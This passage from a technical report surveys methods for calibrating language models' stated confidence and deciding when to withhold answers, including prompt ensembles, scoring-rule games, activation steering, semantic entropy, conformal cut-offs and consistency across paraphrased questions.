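Even a well-worded prompt can therefore get a poor answer when the model's activity contains the information. The presence of that information doesn't mean the model "knows" it is wrong in any stronger sense. Researchers train a probe to read the activity using many questions with known answers, but the model has no such training for reading its own activity. Kumaran and colleagues also found that they could predict correctness from the activity at positions where changing it had no effect on the stated confidence, so a signal that a probe can read may not influence what the model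 writes.

### Combining cautious and confident prompts

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, make use of how easily a prompt's wording shifts the model's stated confidence. They ask each question five times, with instructions ranging from "very cautious" to "very confident". The most cautious version tells the model to assign low confidence to most of its answers. If the answer and the confidence hardly change across the five versions, they treat the answer as reliable.

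It multiplies three quantities:

final confidence = μ × a × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the average of the five stated confidences, σ is their standard deviation, and a is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose the confidences are 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. Then μ is 0.81, σ is about 0.185 and a is 0.8, so the final confidence is 0.81 × 0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 0.53.

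Neither of the last two factors can exceed 1, so disagreement always lowers the result. This suits an overconfident model. The table gives the average calibration error (ECE) over seven sets of questions:

| Model | One neutral prompt | SteerConf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4 | 0.233 | 0.162 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 0.298 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.107 | 0.072 |
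| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | 0.111 | 0.079 |

The ranking of answers also improved. For GPT-4 with reasoning, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.81. Some of this gain comes from asking five times. On five of the question sets, GPT-3.5 with reasoning had an AUROC of 0.56 with one prompt, 0.73 when the researchers repeated that prompt five times and checked whether the answers agreed, and 0.75 with SteerConf. The varied instructions helped calibration more than ranking, with errors of 0.250 for one prompt, 0.187 for the repeated prompt and 0.117 for SteerConf.

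In the same comparison, prompting for five guesses reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error from 0.250 to 0.178 but increased Llama 3's from 0.122 to 0.186.

SteerConf can also make a model's error worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, it raised Llama 3's error on business ethics questions from 0.150 to 0.265. When Miao and Ungar tried it on mathematics problems, it improved the calibration of Mistral and Qwen but raised the error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.149 to 0.463. Llama's stated confidence averaged only 45% to begin with, and the two confident prompts may have pushed it up.

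### Why honest confidence earns the best score

Another approach is to show the model how its stated confidence has turned out in the past. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, do this with a game. The model answers four-option questions, states a confidence c between 25% and 99%, and receives

30 × log₂(4c) points if it is right, and

30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3) points if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected score is 0.6 times the first amount plus 0.4 times the second:

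| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | +20 | −10 | +8.3 |
| 60% | +38 | −27 | +11.9 |
| 90% | +55 | −87 | −1.6 |
| 99% | +60 | −187 | −39.0 |

Stating the honest figure of 60% gives the best expected score. Going from 60% to 99% gains 22 points when the answer is right but loses 160 when it is wrong. For any true probability q, the expected score peaks where the stated confidence c satisfies q / c = (1 − q) / (1 − c), which means c = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. The Brier score is also proper.

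Many scoring rules look fair but are not. Fang and colleagues also tried one that awards c − 0.25 points for a right answer, where c is the stated confidence, and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.2 × (c − 0.25), which grows with c, so it scores best by claiming 99%. The rule therefore rewards exaggeration, although the paper describes it as strictly proper.

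### Putting the record of a game into the prompt

In REHEARSE, the model first plays 50 rounds with questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Software then writes a record of the model's choice, its confidence, the right answer and the score for each round, along with running totals and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". Finally, the software puts this record before every new question and adds "Let's think step by step."

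Fang and colleagues tested four models on academic, general-knowledge and school mathematics questions. They also tested the two parts of the prompt separately, with these averages:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence request only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both (REHEARSE) | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

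The error fell by 58% in total, and reasoning alone accounts for four fifths of that. Reasoning seems to have helped by raising accuracy, with little effect on the stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE and accuracy columns gives an average confidence of roughly 95% for the plain request and 94% with reasoning. The game record lowered the average to about 90%, whether or not the prompt also asked for reasoning.

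The record therefore lowered the models' confidence by about four percentage points. It did not help models that were already reasoning tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUROC fell slightly. The benefit was greatest for the most overconfident models. Llama 3.1 8B's error fell from 0.231 with reasoning alone to 0.176 with the record added. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which was already fairly well calibrated, the full method reduced the error only from 0.101 to 0.087.

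When Fang and colleagues varied the game, a record of ten rounds often worked as well as one of 50, and the improper scoring rule gave an average error only 0.011 higher than the proper one. If the models had been learning to maximize their score, the improper rule should have taught them to exaggerate. They probably responded to the evidence that they had been overconfident, much as GPT-5 mini had responded to the mention of penalties but not to their size. A single sentence telling the model that it tends to be overconfident might achieve much of the same effect, but none of the paper's three ablations tests this.

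### Making the number match the internal signal

Miao and Ungar's remedy acts directly on the model's internal activity. It requires both the probe that predicts accuracy and a steering vector that changes stated confidence.

To build the vector, they asked the model for its confidence on each question using 11 different wordings of the request, some of which led to high numbers and some to low ones. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activity for stated confidences below 25% from its average activity for those above 75%, and averaged these differences over all questions. Because each comparison stays within one question, the vector does not simply reflect which questions are hard. Adding the vector raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. On mathematics problems, the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 18% to 86%.

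The full procedure then works as follows:

1. The probe reads the activity at the end of the prompt and predicts the chance that the model will answer correctly, say 30%.
2. A curve measured beforehand on other questions shows how strongly to apply the vector so that the model states 30% on average.
3. The model rates its confidence with the vector applied at that strength. It solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so its answers are unaffected.

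On mathematics problems, the calibration errors were:

| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering reduced the error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. Miao and Ungar measured this error by comparing the average of 50 confidence ratings with the share of 50 attempts that were right, so these figures are not directly comparable with the single-answer results above. They measured calibration only on mathematics problems and only in small models.

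Most of the benefit comes from the first step, because the probe's prediction is already a confidence estimate. A developer who can compute it could show it directly to the user. Steering also makes the model's own words agree with that estimate, which matters mainly if the model's later text has to be consistent with it.

### Comparison with a trained model

Training can change the link between the internal signal and the stated number permanently. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned three small models with a version of the Brier score. The model assigns a probability qᵢ to writing each percentage i from 0 to 100, and training minimizes

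Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i / 100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This rule is proper, so the best strategy is to write the percentage closest to the true chance of being right.

They trained on one set of questions, HotpotQA, and tested on it and four others. On those four, the average calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.125 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.315 to 0.254 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.380 to 0.210 for Ministral 8B. A prompt-only alternative, which asked for several guesses three times and averaged the confidences, barely reduced Llama's error over all five sets, from 0.277 to 0.276.

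REHEARSE used the same Llama model as ConfTuner and two of the same question sets. Its error was 0.093 on TriviaQA, compared with ConfTuner's 0.039, and 0.106 on school mathematics, compared with ConfTuner's 0.128. The prompts and samples differed, but a frozen model with a good prompt can evidently come close to a trained one on some tasks.

Training does not always fix the problem either. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. The model had rarely stated low confidence before training, so it had few chances to be rewarded for doing so.

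The methods also differ in what a developer needs:

| Method | Access to the weights | Questions with known answers | Requests per new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | No | None | 5 |
| REHEARSE | No | 50 for the game | 1, with a long prompt |
| Activation steering | Yes, to read and change the activity | Many, to fit the probe and the curve | 1 answer, plus 50 ratings in the experiment |
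| ConfTuner | Yes, to change the weights | A training set | 1 |

Customers of a closed model can therefore use only SteerConf and REHEARSE. Activation steering also requires the developer to fit a new probe and steering vector for each model.

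## Letting an outside rule decide whether an answer is shown

A developer can use ordinary code to reject answers below a confidence cut-off instead of relying on the model to abstain. Many models ignored the thresholds in their prompts, but code always applies the cut-off, and the developer can move it without changing the prompt. The code can use the model's stated confidence as the score, or the amount of disagreement among repeated answers, which a developer can measure for any model that returns text.

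### Measuring disagreement

The two-answer check on SimpleQA was a minimal version of this idea. With more samples, the code can measure how much the answers disagree:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, so that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group c, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c).
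4. If the entropy is above the cut-off, show "I don't know". Otherwise, show the answer.

The entropy is zero when all answers agree. With ten samples, it reaches its maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when all ten differ. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is

H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

If the answers split 4-3-3, it is

H = −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.367 + 0.722 ≈ 1.09

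A cut-off of 0.6 would let the first answer through and withhold the second. Entropy also depends on the answers outside the largest group. If four answers agreed and the other six all differed, the largest group would still hold 40%, but the entropy would rise to 1.75.

This approach began with two methods from 2023. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, compares a passage with other passages sampled from the same model, without looking anything up. Semantic entropy, by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, introduced the grouping of answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They put two answers in the same group if a language model finds that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The grouping can fail. When some answers gave the exact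 launch date of a television service and others gave only the year, the method treated them as disagreeing.

Comparing every pair of ten sampled answers in both directions takes 90 checks on top of generating the samples, although merging identical answers first removes many of these checks. If the cut-off requires all the answers to agree, the code can save money by stopping at the first disagreement.

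### How well disagreement predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. On average, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed from the token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning gave 0.69, because it counted differences in wording as uncertainty. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.70.

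*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on the newer models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 130 prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as listing three colors as a JSON array. The code sampled five responses to each prompt, extracted the final answer from each, and used the most common one. It grouped answers by exact match instead of by meaning.

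All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them (9.5%). In the other 99, where the answers split, the most common answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Withholding the split cases would catch 61 of 101 errors and keep 381 of 419 right answers, which gives a targeting score (J) of about 0.51. The results at different cut-offs imply that even when only one of the five answers differed, the majority was wrong about half of the time.

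The constraint tasks make the method look better than it is. They account for about 30 of the 101 errors, and disagreement predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.96. But the code already checked whether each reply met the constraint, so a developer could just reject the replies that failed. The AUROC was only 0.66 for multiple-choice questions and 0.68 for mathematics.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

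The 40 errors on which all five samples agreed would pass any check of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's greedy answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the other errors but 0.46 on the self-consistent ones, no better than guessing. The low score follows almost by definition, since semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree.

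Larger models are wrong less often, but a bigger share of their remaining errors gets past the check. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the frequency of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Reasoning has a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned,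 so users would not necessarily see more repeated errors in total, but each wrong answer was more likely to match other samples.

Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. A developer who samples answers to such questions should probably shuffle the options each time.

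A second model can catch some self-consistent errors, the mistakes a model repeats when asked again, because different models tend to make different ones. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and fitted a probe to each model's internal activity. Adding the second probe raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent science errors from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the probes were trained on a different question set, TriviaQA. Neither language model was retrained, but the developer needs labelled answers and access to both models' internal activity.

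### Setting the cut-off on labelled questions

A cut-off of 0.6 means little until somebody checks how often the answers below it are wrong. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use questions with known answers to choose a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. When the guarantee limits an error rate, the approach is called risk control.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a recent version. The developer first runs the frozen model on the labelled questions and records each answer's uncertainty score and whether it was wrong. For every candidate cut-off, the code then counts the n answers that would pass and the share r of them that are wrong. Because r could be low by luck, the code adds a safety margin. The simpler of the paper's two formulas, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, is

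upper bound = r + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

where γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above the bound. Finally, the code picks the largest cut-off whose upper bound is no higher than the target error rate. If no cut-off qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

Suppose the target is 10%, γ is 5%, and 1,000 answers pass a given cut-off, of which 80 are wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, but the upper bound is 11.9%, so the cut-off fails. The second formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, works out exactly which true error rates are compatible with 80 errors in 1,000. It gives about 9.6%, so the same cut-off passes. (According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), an earlier method called COIN already used confidence bounds in this way.)

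Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using semantic entropy over ten samples as the score. They split the questions at random into two halves 100 times, set the cut-off on one half and measured errors on the other. These are results for four of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Errors with no filter | Target 10%: errors among answers | Target 10%: coverage | Target 5%: errors among answers | Target 5%: coverage | Target 5%: splits with no valid cut-off |
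|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 8.6% | 52% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 of 100 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 8.6% | 57% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 9.0% | 94% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 8.8% | 100% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |

The guarantee does not make the score any better at finding errors. A poor score just forces the rule to withhold more answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte on the least that any such rule must withhold. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the target is α, the minimum is

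(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A rule that withheld only wrong answers would reach this minimum. For Qwen2.5 3B and a target of 10%, the minimum is 7% of the questions, but the actual rule withheld 48%. It withheld nearly three quarters of the wrong answers and more than 40% of the right ones, so its J was only about 0.3.

### What the guarantee covers

Dong and Shinnou's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ (say 95%), the procedure will use the labelled questions to choose either a cut-off whose true error rate is within the target or no cut-off at all. This error rate is an average over all the answers shown, so answers about one topic can be wrong far more often than the target allows.

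A split where no cut-off qualifies counts as a success, which matters when cut-offs rarely qualify. For Vicuna 7B, a cut-off qualified for the 5% target in only one of 100 splits, and the error rate there was 5.7%. On another question set, one qualified for Vicuna 13B in 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%. A cut-off that rarely qualifies may have qualified by luck, so a developer shouldn't keep drawing new samples until one does.

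Testing many cut-offs on the same questions creates a similar problem, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. The theorem therefore requires K candidate cut-offs to be fixed in advance, with γ set to δ/K for each. In their experiments, however, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the labelled set as a cut-off and used the full δ each time. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover their results, though nearly all the average error rates stayed within the target.

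*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of luck can make a published method, LEC, exceed its target error rate, α. LEC adds 1 − α for every wrong answer that passes and subtracts α for every right one, then takes the largest cut-off at which the total is −1 or lower. With a target of 10%, 8 wrong and 92 right answers give 8 × 0.9 − 92 × 0.1 = −2, which is low enough. But the total goes up and down as the cut-off rises, so LEC may choose a cut-off where the total dipped by chance. The paper includes a constructed case in which LEC exceeds its target even though all the questions come from the same source.

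Their corrected method limits the error rate averaged over many possible sets of labelled questions. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit that holds with 95% probability for the cut-off a developer uses. For example, if half of the possible sets led to an error rate of 5% and half to 14%, with equal coverage, the average would be 9.5%, which meets a 10% limit.

Other guarantees limit the error rate across all questions, including those the system declines to answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that an earlier conformal method by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) does this, counting abstentions as harmless. If a system answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, its error rate by that measure is 5%, but half of the answers its users see are wrong.

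All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones, as if a single pool of questions had been split at random into the two sets. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The random splits make it true by design, so the results above confirm the mathematics but don't test the assumption. The guarantees also require the model to stay the same, and a later section covers what happens when a provider replaces it. They count an answer as wrong only if the grader marks it wrong. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.6.

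A guarantee can also limit needless abstention. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that lack necessary information. Its code counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the reasoning trace and stops the model when they become too frequent. To set the limit, the researchers run the model on answerable questions only and record the highest frequency in each trace. With 99 such traces, the limit for a 5% rate of false stops is the 95th smallest value. The highest frequency for a new answerable question is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. The developer doesn't need examples of unanswerable questions, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many of those the rule will catch. The researchers note that real deployments rarely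 satisfy exchangeability, which the guarantee assumes, and they test their rules on kinds of questions that differ from those used to set the limit.

### Answers that contain many claims

So far, each answer has been a single fact that is either right or wrong. A biography contains many claims, and two samples may differ because one covers the person's family and the other their career. If 20 claims each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole text has no errors only 36% of the time, so withholding every text with an error would mean withholding most texts.

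Farquhar and colleagues therefore check each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the texts into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answers each question three more times, and the code computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a biography with seven claims and two questions per claim would need 42 extra answers, plus the requests to write the questions and compare the answers.

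A developer can remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole text. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* credits Mohri and Hashimoto with a conformal version of this method, which filters claims so that those remaining are factual with a guaranteed probability. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) also sets a cut-off on scores for individual claims. People or software must label the claims in its calibration texts as true or false, which takes far more work than grading short answers.

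### Training a separate selector

A developer can train a second component to detect wrong answers, rather than relying on disagreement, while the answering model stays frozen. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B. They collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a small set of additional weights to predict, from the question and the answer, whether the answer was right. These weights are active only during this check, so they do not change the answers. The researchers used another 500 TriviaQA questions to convert the resulting scores into calibrated probabilities.

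They compared this selector with a simpler filter that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. For the filter, they asked the original model whether the proposed answer was true, took the probabilities of "True" and "False", and fitted a two-parameter formula to the same 500 questions. They also used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the answering model to abstain on their own. The table gives averages over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0.

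| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
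| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, both outside rules did much better than the prompt, and the selector beat the filter at both thresholds. At 65%, both showed about 40% of the answers, but 16% of those the selector showed were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. This difference accounted for most of the selector's gain in score. At 85%, the filter showed answers to only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector showed answers to 21% of them, with an error rate of 11%. The comparison with the models trained to abstain is less reliable, because each learned from only 504 questions and their results varied widely between training runs.

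On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the selector still ranked answers better than the filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But both scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. The probabilities learned on TriviaQA were far too high for the new questions. At the 65% threshold, no more than about 35% of the answers shown should have been wrong, but 46% of the selector's and 63% of the filter's were.

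Strict grading explains part of this. A person reviewed 75 NQ-Open replies and found that 19 the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades brought the selector's score to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than never answering. Some ability to recognize errors therefore carried over to the new questions, but the cut-off did not, so a developer would need new labelled questions to reset it.

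### Comparison with models trained to abstain

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared outside rules with trained abstention more closely. It used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and the question sets Natural Questions (NQ), PopQA and TriviaQA. For each model trained to abstain, it set the outside rule to answer the same number of questions as that model.

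At equal coverage, a method can have a lower error rate either because it answers better or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. Write r₀ for the original model's error rate, c for coverage, A for the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D for the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Then

error rate among answers = r₀ / c − A − D × (1 − c) / c

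In the report's first example, 40 of 100 answers were wrong, and a prompt withheld 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. So r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.6, A is 0 and D is 0.75, and the formula gives 0.667 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.167, the same error rate calculated earlier for the answers that were shown.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains a model by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones, and scoring abstentions in between. When TruthRL abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. When the frozen original model abstained based on semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%, but with token probability it was only 59.5%, so the choice of score matters a great deal. TruthRL's advantage came from its answers, because training raised A to about 5 percentage points.

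They then trained models only for accuracy and let an outside rule decide when to abstain, based on a score. The score came from either semantic entropy, which needs no training, or a probe of the model's internal activity that they fitted to labelled answers. The table shows average error rates among the answers given. Each row is measured at the coverage of the method it names. R-Tuning and UCPO are two other ways of training a model to abstain.

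| Trained method | Trained to abstain | Frozen model, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Without training, the outside rule beat two of the three trained methods and lost to TruthRL by about four points. Training the model for accuracy closed most of that gap, but it changes the model's weights.

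These results come from favorable conditions. The researchers trained a separate model for each question set and tested it on questions from the same set, so they did not examine whether the gains hold on other datasets. They also matched coverage by ranking the test answers and keeping the most confident ones, but a deployed system has to set its cut-off before it sees the questions.

With an outside rule, a developer can choose any coverage by moving the cut-off, which is a practical advantage even where TruthRL makes fewer errors. To make TruthRL more or less cautious, Zhang and colleagues retrained it with three different rewards for abstaining, but coverage differed by less than five percentage points among the three versions in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

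## Keeping answers consistent across rephrased and related questions

The sampling checks described above repeat one question word for word. But users phrase the same question in different ways and ask related questions whose answers should be consistent. A model can pass a sampling check on every question and still contradict itself from one question to another.

### How often rewording changes the result

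In the worst case, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results in 47% of paraphrase sets. That figure would mean little if the paraphrases had changed the questions, so the researchers filtered them. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate inference model checked that the paraphrase and the original implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

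These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the 13 models:

| Questions | Right with the original wording | Right with every wording | Majority result differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 84.6% | 4.9% |

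On the factual questions, a "result" is right, wrong or not attempted. A model that names two different wrong people when asked twice counts as consistent, so these figures understate how often the answer itself changed.

The GSM8K results may overstate the inconsistency. Human agreement was lowest there, at 92.4%, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If 7.6% of the paraphrases had changed the meaning, independently of one another, about half of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase, and part of the drop from 94% to 70% would come from those changes in meaning. Keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted lowered GPT-4.1's figure in the last column from 3.1% to 2.0%. It lowered Llama 3 8B's only from 13.7% to 13.1%, so the small model's instability was mostly real.

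Reasoning before answering made models more consistent on average, but not on every kind of question. It lowered Qwen3 32B's rate of mismatch between original and majority answers from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change their answers when a question is reworded. They gave 34 models about 53,000 four-option questions from six tests, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. They always took the most probable option, so random sampling did not affect the answers. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, which the researchers say need further validation.

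They also found that among models with more than 15 billion weights, the more consistent ones were more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relation was reversed (−0.51), which the researchers could not fully explain. A possible reason is that some of the weakest models may have always chosen the same option number, so their answers stayed the same however the question was worded. Six of them had almost identical scores on every test, between 22% and 27%, which is what a model would get by answering this way.

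### Stability as a measure of credibility

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question's wording alone and put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. One arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, began with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with such sentences added, and computed

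C3 = 1 − D(answers to the plain question, answers with added sentences)

where D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They call the score cross-contextual consistency and treat a high value as a sign that the answer is credible. The table shows how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUROC averaged over 16 models, compared with agreement between repeated samples, agreement between paraphrases and stated confidence:

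| Questions | C3 | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 had the highest AUROC on all six question sets, including biographies and computer code. It led repeated sampling by a modest 0.015 to 0.079, and it needs 60 answers per question. The definition also fails to detect guessing when a model chooses among the same options in the same proportions with and without the extra sentence, because the distance is then zero and the guesses count as stable.

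Agreement between answers to paraphrased questions did worse than agreement between answers to the same question repeated unchanged on all six sets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the question's meaning, a problem that also appeared on GSM8K. They also found questions to which models consistently gave the same wrong answer, especially in the statistics set.

### Why "be consistent" cannot link separate requests

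A developer could simply write "be consistent" in the system prompt. Within one conversation this gives the model something to work with, because its earlier answers are in the context. Across separate requests it does not. Suppose one request asks whether a swallow is a bird and another asks whether a swallow is a fish. Both contain the instruction, but neither contains the answer to the other. With sampling, the chance of getting "yes" to both is therefore just a product:

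P(yes to both) = P(yes | bird question, instruction) × P(yes | fish question, instruction)

If the two probabilities are 90% and 60%, the model contradicts itself 54% of the time. The instruction can change either number, but it cannot make one answer depend on the other, even with greedy decoding.

An instruction that fixes part of the answer, such as "Give distances in kilometers, rounded to the nearest ten," makes separate answers agree in form, because the model can follow it in each request without seeing the others. Writing facts into the prompt makes answers agree on those facts in the same way.

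### Putting earlier answers in the context

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) automated this. The software stores every yes-or-no answer that a frozen question-answering model gives and puts three relevant ones in front of each new question. The model wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when its earlier answer "Swallows are not fish" was in the context.

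The software can pick the three stored answers at random from those about the same animal, or it can choose the ones that a wrong reply would contradict most strongly. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a "no" would contradict "A poodle is a dog" and "A poodle is a mammal", so the software includes those two.

This makes later answers depend on earlier ones, which can help or hurt. Kassner and colleagues note that the stored answers may be false. If the model had first answered that a swallow is a fish, the same reminder would have pushed it toward saying that a swallow has gills. The order of the questions therefore matters too, because an earlier mistake can influence more answers.

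### Taking a majority over paraphrases

A developer can write software that has a model rephrase a user's question several times, sends each version as a separate request and returns the most common answer. This makes two users who word the same question differently more likely to get the same answer. They may still get different answers, because the model starts from different wordings and so generates different paraphrases.

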